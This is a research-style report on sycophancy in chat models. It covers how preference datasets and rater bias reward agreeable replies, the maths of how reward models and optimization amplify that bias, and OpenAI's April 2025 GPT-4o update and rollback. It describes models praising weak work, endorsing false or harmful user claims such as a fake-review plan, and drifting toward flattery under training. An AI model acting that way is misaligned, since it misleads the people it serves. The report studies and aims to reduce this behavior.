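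Naveed and Fain varied whose work was under review, but they measured the chatbot's behavior, not anyone's reaction to it. Using a published test, they asked for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. When the user claimed to have written the piece, the default version's feedback became more positive in about 80% of the cases where there was a difference, compared with 46% when the user claimed not to have written it. Claims about liking the piece had a larger effect than claims about authorship. Feedback became more positive in 95% of cases when the user claimed to like the piece and in only 2% when the user claimed to dislike it.

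The default version therefore treats authors more gently than other people and echoes whatever opinion they express. Training on ratings by people who wanted their opinions confirmed could produce this behavior, but so could other kinds of training.

None of these experiments gave the same feedback to an author and a stranger and compared their ratings. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues list self-esteem among the traits they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues may have some of the data needed to study its effect, since their participants compared themselves with the average person before the three weeks began. Their data is public, so other researchers could check whether participants who started with a low opinion of themselves found the sycophantic chatbot less helpful than the others did.

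## What existing preference datasets reward

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to flatter or challenge people. Most preference data instead compares ordinary assistants' replies, which differ in many ways besides how much they agree with the user. Three research teams have checked existing datasets and found that people slightly prefer the more agreeable reply. In the most detailed analysis, the strength of this preference depended heavily on the dataset and on what the user had said.

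### Matching the user's beliefs

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) includes an early analysis of 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that raters prefer a reply when the other features are equal.

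The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was the most predictive feature in the main analysis, ahead of authority, empathy and truthfulness. It was still among the best predictors when the researchers varied their method, but not always the best.

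Friendliness and politeness ranked well below matching the user's beliefs as predictors of raters' preferences, so raters weren't simply rewarding good manners. But the result doesn't separate sycophancy from warranted agreement. Including truthfulness in the regression should help, but only where GPT-4, which labeled the replies, noticed which one was more accurate.

Sharma and colleagues also tested mixed pairs directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and had a language model write two replies to a user who expressed each one. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed, and to make it unusually persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five online crowdworkers judged each pair without being able to look anything up. They tended to choose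 the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

These crowdworkers had not written the messages, so their self-image wasn't at stake. Their mistakes suggest that a good argument for a false belief can also persuade raters who didn't write the message. A rater who had written it would read the same argument and might also want it to be right.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored corrections very differently depending on their wording. When the correction was a bare remark such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", the model scored the agreeing reply higher for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about people, because the model was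 trained on a mix of human and AI judgments. Still, an experiment that compares flattery with a one-line correction could make raters seem more attached to flattery than they are.

### Comfort and vague advice

People who ask for advice often don't state a belief that a chatbot could repeat back to them, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for less obvious forms of sycophancy. It starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people want to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect someone's face by validating their feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or leaving their assumptions unchallenged.

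The researchers used GPT-4o to look for these behaviors in replies to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets (LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM), and in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows how common each behavior was.

| Behavior | Advice, chosen replies | Advice, rejected replies | HH-RLHF, chosen replies | HH-RLHF, rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's feelings or perspective | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
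| Avoiding clear guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's assumptions | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The first two behaviors were significantly more common in chosen replies. The third, accepting a user's assumptions, was not, and it is the closest of the three to endorsing a mistake. Raters seem to have slightly preferred comforting replies, but not to have cared whether a reply questioned their premises.

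Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward sycophancy, which is true by their definition. But whether validation is sycophantic depends on the situation. For example, a new mother who finds it hard to make friends may simply deserve sympathy. In addition, UltraFeedback's preferences come from an AI, so the figures for advice don't describe human raters alone.

### Checking whether the user was right

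In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website where members of the public vote between two models' replies) and Community Alignment (the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). They kept the roughly 41,800 examples in which the user had made at least one claim.

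An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first labeled each claim. The labels included valid, invalid (evidence refutes the claim), unsupported (evidence is lacking), contested (experts disagree) and unverifiable (for example, that the user's boss had yelled at her). The grader then scored each reply from 0, for a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, for explicit validation, with neutral replies and clarifying questions in between.

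A reply could count as inappropriate agreement without telling the user she was right. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and a sycophantic reply calls the science "complex and still debated".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters chose the more agreeable of two replies with how often they chose the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points in favor of agreeable replies.

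| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The margin depends partly on how often the two replies were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, so they favored agreement about equally in those two datasets even though the margins differ. In Community Alignment, raters chose the more agreeable reply 52% of the time.

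Two other AI graders also found positive margins in all three datasets, although one found a larger margin in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF. When judging which reply in a pair was more agreeable, or whether neither was, any two graders gave the same answer for only 54% to 61% of pairs. If the graders' errors were random, those errors would push the measured margins toward zero, so the real preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

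The margins were much smaller for inappropriate agreement alone, at +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. The opposite mistake, challenging a user who is right, was less common in chosen replies than in rejected ones, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Raters therefore prefer agreeable replies partly because they reasonably dislike mistaken criticism.

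### Claims about morality, oneself and one's own work

If raters want to protect their self-image, they should prefer agreement most strongly when a claim concerns their own work or conduct. The table shows the margins for the kinds of claim relevant to this prediction, with valid factual claims for comparison.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
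| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, about morality or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morality or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own qualities | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Claims about the user's own actions or work come closest to the case of the woman asking about her short story. When such claims were valid, raters preferred agreement about as strongly as they did for valid claims about facts, or slightly less. This gives no sign that self-image mattered, but the comparison is weak because many messages contained both kinds of claim. Invalid claims about the user's own work would be a better test, but the researchers' main results leave them out. The researchers do report a margin of +7.0 for such claims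 among American raters in Community Alignment, but it came from only 186 pairs, too few to rule out chance.

The largest margin in the table, +23.4, is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. This category mainly covers users' judgments of other people and of social situations, so the margin may not reflect Tappin and McKay's finding that people overrate themselves most on moral traits. In one of the researchers' examples, a tenant's daughter fell ill after the landlord ignored black mold, and the tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. A reply that endorses the plan takes the tenant's side, but the tenant may want that reply more out of anger at the landlord than out of a wish to feel virtuous.

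The other datasets do not show a similar result. The margin for invalid moral claims was only +3.4 in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which suggests that not all groups of raters want support for their moral judgments.

The −7.7 for unsupported claims about the user's own qualities is not clear evidence against self-enhancement, although it seems to be, since raters preferred the reply that agreed less. The researchers measured agreement, not praise, and people's unsupported beliefs about themselves can be too harsh as well as too generous. A reply that reassures a user who wrongly calls herself a hopeless writer counts as a challenge. To learn whether the result supports self-enhancement or self-verification, researchers would need to separate users who overrated themselves from those who underrated themselves.

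Some of these figures may also be unreliable. The researchers reported a margin for any category with more than 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, 40% of them ties, the margin of error would be about 15 points in either direction, so a result like −2.3 could easily be chance. In the detailed breakdowns, a message with several claims took the label of its least valid one, so a message listed under "invalid, about morality" might contain a sound moral judgment next to a factual mistake.

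### Defensive users and serious questions

The grader also judged how open each user seemed to disagreement. It rated openness as low if users sounded defensive or emotional, treated the matter as settled, or signaled that they wanted validation, and as high if they invited criticism or presented the claim as an open question.

When users' claims were valid, raters preferred agreement more strongly if the user seemed less open. The margin was +21.8 for low openness and +13.4 for high openness in Chatbot Arena, +19.3 and +13.9 in HH-RLHF, and +8.6 and +3.2 in Community Alignment. When Chatbot Arena users invited criticism of an invalid claim, the margin was −3.5, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

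Chatbot Arena's voters were judging replies to their own messages, so a defensive message probably came from a defensive rater. The result suggests that the same kind of reply can win or lose depending on what the person asking wanted. But people can also sound unreceptive because they honestly believe they are right, and the openness ratings don't separate this from self-enhancement. The pattern also didn't hold for unverifiable claims in HH-RLHF, where the margin was slightly larger among open users.

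The researchers also compared claims by their stakes, meaning how much harm could follow if the model wrongly agreed or disagreed. Rater stakes are different, since a rater can judge a question about chest pain without gaining or losing anything herself.

| Dataset | Margin at low stakes | Margin at high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | +1.0 | +1.8 |

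HH-RLHF was the only dataset in which people became more willing to accept correction as the stakes rose. Its instructions to crowdworkers may help explain why. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reproduce them in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to these instructions, the AI should be especially humble on important or sensitive questions and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A worker who followed them would have had reason to reject a reply that confidently endorsed a risky plan.

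Chatbot Arena users with serious questions may have been asking about problems in their own lives, and so may have wanted support more than users with trivial questions did. This is a guess, because serious questions probably also differed from trivial ones in subject and in how upset the users were.

### Who wrote the messages and who judged the replies

The three datasets also differ in how people produced them.

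| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Paid crowdworkers | Members of the public | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
| Author of the messages | The rater | The rater | The rater, except for some preset opening messages |
| What raters had to choose | The more helpful and honest reply | The better reply | The reply that best fitted their own preferences, values and interests |
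| Replies compared | Two, from the same model or different ones | Two, usually from different models | Four, most of them written to reflect different values |

HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote their own requests. According to Bai and colleagues, each worker typed a message, received two replies, chose one and continued the conversation. By this report's definition they were author-raters, unlike the contractors who ranked replies to other people's prompts for InstructGPT. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrongly describe them as playing a simulated user and choosing the more helpful reply "as if they had written the requests".

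Some of these conversations can still fairly be called "simulated", because the workers were paid to think of things to ask. One suggestion they received was to copy a Reddit post and have the AI rewrite it in the style of a newspaper. A worker who did so would have had no pride in the original text. Other workers may well have asked about their own plans or problems, but the dataset doesn't record which messages were sincere.

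The instructions also discouraged flattery. Bai and colleagues told workers to reward only helpful and honest replies, and that "lying isn't helpful". But such instructions can't do much about falsehoods that workers don't notice. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

At one stage, about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data, so the habits of a few people could also have had a large effect. The researchers then discarded comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference. If self-image mainly influences close choices, this would have removed some of the choices it affected most.

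The team tried having workers review one another's conversations and rate the same pairs of replies. This is almost the comparison needed to detect bias in workers who rate replies to their own messages. But the team intended the reviews as a quality check, and dropped them because workers who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores however good their work was. The team didn't report whether workers chose agreeable replies in their own conversations more often than the reviewers did.

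Community Alignment's raters had the weakest preference for agreeable replies of the three datasets, even though they were told to go by personal opinion alone and had the least guidance about quality.

### Why the datasets can't show the effect of the rater's role

The rater's role may explain the differences. Chatbot Arena's voters were ordinary users asking their own questions, while Community Alignment's annotators were paid to express their values and sometimes judged replies to messages they hadn't written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have judged with their values more in mind, while the voters chose what they liked.

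This may be right, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure. Community Alignment's replies came from a model told to represent diverse values, so a rater might have chosen between a religious answer and a secular one that agreed with her equally. This could explain why nearly 70% of its comparisons were ties. The grader also found claims about users' own qualities in 37% of Community Alignment's examples, compared with about 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Language is a less likely explanation, because Community Alignment's margin was only +0.7 even among its English examples.

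HH-RLHF's workers and Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages. Community Alignment's annotators did too in most comparisons, because they wrote every message after the first. None of the three datasets consists mainly of third-party ratings, so comparing them can't show how much third-party raters would reduce the bias.

Community Alignment allows a fairer comparison within a single dataset. The same annotators rated replies to preset opening messages and to openings they wrote themselves, under the same instructions and with replies generated in a similar way. If authorship matters, they should have preferred agreement more strongly when the message was theirs. The messages would still differ in content, but researchers could match them by subject and validity of the claims. The annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words, so researchers could check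 whether they more often mentioned feeling supported when they had written the message. The data is public, but it doesn't include what the annotators thought of themselves.

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They measured a preference for agreement that was small, varied between datasets and was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

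The first two points are well supported. If people generally preferred flattery, the preference should also appear in Community Alignment, but the chosen reply there was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. The third point fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where voters' strongest reported preference for agreement came when users made invalid moral claims. A developer training on Chatbot Arena's votes would have good reason to worry about advice on quarrels, even though the dataset's average margin is modest.

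The researchers point out that warranted agreement can also teach a reward model to favor flattery. Suppose most users in a dataset are right about most things, and raters sensibly choose the replies that say so. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to recognize when users are right, but it might instead learn the simpler rule that replies that agree are better. It would then give high scores to replies that agree with users who are wrong, even though no rater had rewarded flattery.

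The researchers didn't train models on the ratings, so they couldn't test whether this happens, or whether training makes a small preference for agreement larger. They recommend that developers separately check how raters treat valid and invalid claims, then rebalance the data before training. For the writer's request, this would mean including enough weak stories for which raters chose the honest criticism.

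## How rating bias reaches the model, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In existing datasets, raters choose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. How much this slight preference matters depends on how training affects it. Shapira and colleagues trace it mathematically from the ratings to the reward model and then to the assistant's behavior.

### From ratings to rewards

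The Bradley-Terry model gives every reply a score and assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If p is the chance that a reply wins, then

score difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance means a difference of 0, a 60% chance means 0.405, and a 90% chance means 2.2. The right-hand side is known as the log-odds of winning.

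Suppose a writer wrongly believes that her story is ready for magazines, and a chatbot could either agree with her or correct her. The reward model can learn to score one kind of reply above the other only from mixed pairs, which contain one of each. Shapira and colleagues therefore take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply and average them over all the mixed pairs for a prompt. This mixed-pair bias statistic is positive when raters lean toward agreement and negative when they lean toward correction.

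The matching quantity for the reward model is the mean reward gap, the average score of the agreeing replies minus the average score of the correcting ones. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the gap equals the bias statistic. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward model will therefore score agreement 0.405 higher.

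Real choices don't always fit a set of scores. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. Suppose the raters' choices and the reward model's predictions never split more unevenly than 70 to 30. A bias of 0.405 then guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than about 8.5 percentage points on average. With a bias of 0.1, the errors must average less than about 2 points for the guarantee to hold.

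### From rewards to behavior

Training balances a reply's score against the penalty for changing the assistant too much. Shapira and colleagues express that balance as a single number, the optimization strength, which is higher when the score counts for more relative to the penalty. If training finds the best possible balance, it multiplies the chance of each reply by e^(strength × score), then rescales the chances to add up to 100%.

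In this example with invented numbers, a model agrees with mistaken writers 40% of the time before this training. For simplicity, all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another. Raters prefer agreement in 60% of mixed pairs, so the reward gap between the two is 0.405.

The original odds of agreement are 40 to 60, or 0.67 to 1. At strength 1, training multiplies them by 1.5, which makes them even, so the model agrees 50% of the time. At strength 5, training multiplies the original odds by 1.5 five times, or by about 7.6 in total. The odds become about 5 to 1, and the model agrees 84% of the time.

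Now suppose half the labels come from different raters, who prefer agreement in only 45% of mixed pairs. The pooled rate is then 52.5%.

| Raters | Agreement preferred in mixed pairs | Reward gap | Model agrees at strength 1 | Model agrees at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters only | 60% | 0.405 | 50% | 84% |
| Half original, half different | 52.5% | 0.100 | 42% | 52% |
| Different raters only | 45% | −0.201 | 35% | 20% |

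Mixing the two groups prevents most of the increase, but the model still becomes more agreeable. Any gap above zero raises agreement, and stronger optimization raises it further. The model's agreement would fall below 40% only if the pooled raters chose the correction more than half the time. The two groups could stand for people who label replies to their own prompts and strangers, in line with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about the first group, but the 60% and 45% are not measurements of either.

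The general theorem doesn't require equal scores within each group. It shows that the change in agreement depends on a covariance, which measures whether two things tend to occur together. Here they are whether a reply agrees with the user and how large its multiplier, e^(strength × score), is. For replies that either agree or correct, the result is

change in agreement = a × c × (M₁ − M₀) / M

where a and c are the original shares of agreeing and correcting replies, M₁ and M₀ are the average multipliers in those two groups, and M is the average over all replies. In the example at strength 1, this gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.2 = 0.10, which is the rise from 40% to 50%.

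Because of the a × c part, training changes little if the original model almost never agrees with a particular mistake. If the model praised weak stories only 1% of the time, strength 5 would raise that to about 7%. Biased ratings should therefore do the most harm on questions where the model could easily go either way. The model is probably more likely to go either way on whether a short story works than on whether seven times eight is 54.

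### Frequent wins and rare losses

Agreement can win most mixed pairs and still have the lower average score, because the bias statistic averages log-odds rather than wins. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing replies praise the boat story believably, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth compares the story to Chekhov and wins 1% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of mixed pairs. A 60% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.405, and a 1% chance to −4.6, so the average is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however often agreement wins, if the rare losses are bad enough.

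This is only slightly reassuring, because the average score predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak. As optimization gets stronger, the absurd Chekhov replies all but disappear, so their low scores no longer matter, while believable praise keeps its advantage and becomes more common. In this example, agreement falls only at strengths below about 0.1, and by a tiny amount. By strength 5 it has risen from 40% to 82%.

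Rare replies can also favor correction. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at strength 1 it rises from 40% to 48%. At strength 2, the high-scoring corrections become much more common and agreement falls to 19%. Raters don't have to like corrections in general, but the model must already be able to write a few that they like very much. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model scored corrections with explanations far above bare ones, which suggests that the well-liked corrections may be those that explain the error.

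### Why more ratings don't remove a shared bias

Raters' unrelated biases cancel out in a large dataset. If some raters love bulleted lists and others hate them, their preferences will roughly balance. But a bias that pushes most raters in the same direction remains however large the dataset is.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), if a fraction f of the ratings come from people whose chance of choosing a certain kind of reply has shifted by d, the overall chance shifts by f × d, no matter how many ratings there are. For instance, if the chance rises by 15 percentage points for a fifth of the ratings, an overall rate of 50% becomes 53%, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. In the example of the mistaken writers, that gap would raise agreement from 40% to 55% at strength 5.

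With more data, the reward model estimates the 53% more precisely. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a 3-point bias can't be distinguished from chance. With 10,000, it is about 1 point, and the reward model can learn the bias reliably.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect a different bias: raters who work under prolonged stress come to prefer emotionally validating replies. They offer this as a hypothesis, without measurements from real raters. They also note that raters who work in the same conditions may judge alike. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their ratings are only about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. This correlation makes a shared bias harder to measure accurately, but doesn't make it larger.

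Each author-rater wants to believe in her own story and has no interest in anyone else's, but they share a bias toward replies that praise the person asking. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about opinions. If a dataset contains equal numbers of users on each side of a political question, and raters reward agreement with both, the reward model can learn to favor agreement itself. Balancing the opinions in a dataset therefore doesn't remove the bias. Checking whether raters agree with one another doesn't detect it either, because people with the same bias tend to agree.

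### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models favor agreement with a mistake. They used general-knowledge and mathematics questions from a published sycophancy test. In each prompt, the user either suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or objects to the assistant's answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

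The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user objected than when the user suggested an answer, and similar across three reward models of very different sizes. The accurate replies scored at least as high for the remaining prompts, so these reward models don't simply reward agreement.

Style may account for part of the 30% to 40%. The instructions to support the user probably also made replies more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some agreement may also have been harmless. In one prompt, the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer.

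The researchers next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts whether optimization makes replies more or less sycophantic. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Raising N strengthens the optimization without any retraining. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

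Part of this result was almost inevitable, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. But the researchers had measured the gap on replies that one model wrote to specification, and that gap correctly predicted the direction for ordinary replies from another model. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before it.

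Unlike training, best-of-N selection depends only on which reply scores highest, not on the size of its lead, so a small bias can have as much effect as a large one. In the simplified example, where every agreeing reply scores higher than every correction, picking the best of four replies gives an agreeing one unless all four are corrections. The chance of agreement is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, whether the gap is 0.405 or 0.1. Adding the more critical raters would not help until it brought the gap down to zero. Real scores vary within each group, which makes the effect less extreme.

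To test this in actual training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges in place of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, an AI wrote one set of grading rules emphasizing it and another emphasizing its opposite. The rules for supportiveness, for example, rewarded replies that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for rules about agreement. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under each set of rules and counted how often the copies agreed when they shouldn't have.

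| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the rules emphasized the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

After 1,000 steps the difference had the same sign for all 20 values. This supports the claim that longer optimization enlarges a bias in the reward. But the increase, from 36.9% to 39.9%, was much smaller than the rise from 40% to 84% in the simplified example. The researchers had also chosen values that were likely to show an effect. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

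### A penalty for agreement

If the reward model overrates agreement, developers can subtract something from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic:

penalty = ln(M₁ / M₀) / strength

where M₁ and M₀ are again the average multipliers for agreeing and correcting replies. If M₁ is no larger than M₀, the penalty is zero. In the example at strength 5, it is ln(7.6) / 5, or 0.405, which exactly cancels the reward gap. The model then goes on agreeing with mistaken writers 40% of the time.

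They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the result of ordinary training the least. Because it applies equally to every agreeing reply, training can still favor the clearer or better-written ones. But it only preserves the original model's behavior, so a model that already flattered users would continue to do so. A separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so they suggest a single average penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They did not train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

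An automated detector has to recognize when the user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them, which is difficult. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only hint at their beliefs, that a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement, and that training may exploit the detector's errors.

Suppose, in the same example, that the detector catches four out of five agreeing replies and misses the subtlest fifth. The missed replies aren't penalized, so they keep their full advantage. At strength 5, agreement rises from 40% to about 61%, and the detector now misses around two-thirds of the agreeing replies. The writer would hear less often that her story is ready for magazines. She might instead hear that its quiet dialogue "trusts the reader", which is just as misleading but harder to detect.

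A detector that looks for agreement would also miss praise for the self-doubting writer's weak story, because the praise contradicts her own view of it. A detector would have to compare the praise with the story's quality to catch it.

### How much flattery comes from the ratings

A model first learns from huge amounts of text, then from examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and usually only then from human preference ratings. It could pick up flattery at any of these stages.

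Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied three sycophancy tests to three families of small models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training.

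This challenges the common belief that preference training is the main cause, but it is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, under which optimization amplifies a tendency the model already has, in a direction that depends on the reward. If reward gaps vary in sign, one would expect increases in some cases and decreases in others. Yang and colleagues also found signs of bias in the preference data. In all three families, the preferred replies matched the models' internal representation of sycophancy more closely than the rejected ones did.

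Ratings may also have influenced the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues note that much of the material for this stage came from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. A small model could therefore learn a flattering style that human raters had rewarded in another model. The researchers could not check this because the commercial developers don't publish their training data.

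The answer also seems to depend on the kind of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models that had learned only from text already shifted toward an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if a professor had suggested it. But they mostly kept their answers when someone objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Every model with further training gave up its answers more readily than the model it came from. That further training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

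For the writer, this could mean that her opinion of her story would have influenced a chatbot even without human ratings, but that later training made the chatbot more likely to withdraw a criticism when she protests. This is an extrapolation, because Yao and colleagues used questions that had correct answers and weren't about anyone's work.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user ratings making an assistant more flattering is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which gave more technical detail, on May 2.

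According to the second post, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

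Shapira and colleagues' result helps explain how this could happen without any change in users' tastes. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing reply, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 0.4 higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the combined score favors the correction by 0.23. At 50%, it favors the agreeing reply by 0.05, so training would reinforce agreement instead. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't said how it weighted the signals.

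It is unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI described them as a normal part of teaching models how to behave, and said the mistake was to focus "too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it said the update introduced an additional signal based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way.

### Tests that missed the problem

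Before the release, OpenAI's standard automated tests, including those that examined the model's behavior, gave generally good results. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

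The A/B test could not independently check the thumbs signal because its measures included thumbs ratings and users' choices between replies. If people reward flattery when they rate replies, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts their ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees that engineers created many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing among versions by user preference resembles best-of-N selection, but applied to whole models instead of replies. Even if OpenAI had left thumbs ratings out of the training, choosing the version that users liked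 best could have favored a flattering model.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says in its second post that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI more cautiously calls its explanation an early assessment and says that several changes "may have played a part".

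After HH's release, many users complained about it. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Participants in the A/B test may have liked HH because they were asking about plans they cared about, while people who shared absurd examples were judging the flattery as onlookers. That would fit the experiments on targets and bystanders. But those who complained were also a small and unusually vocal group, and some were trying to make the model look foolish.

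### The rollback and the changes that followed

OpenAI decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the late-March version the company restored.

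OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In training, it said it would steer models away from sycophancy more explicitly and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

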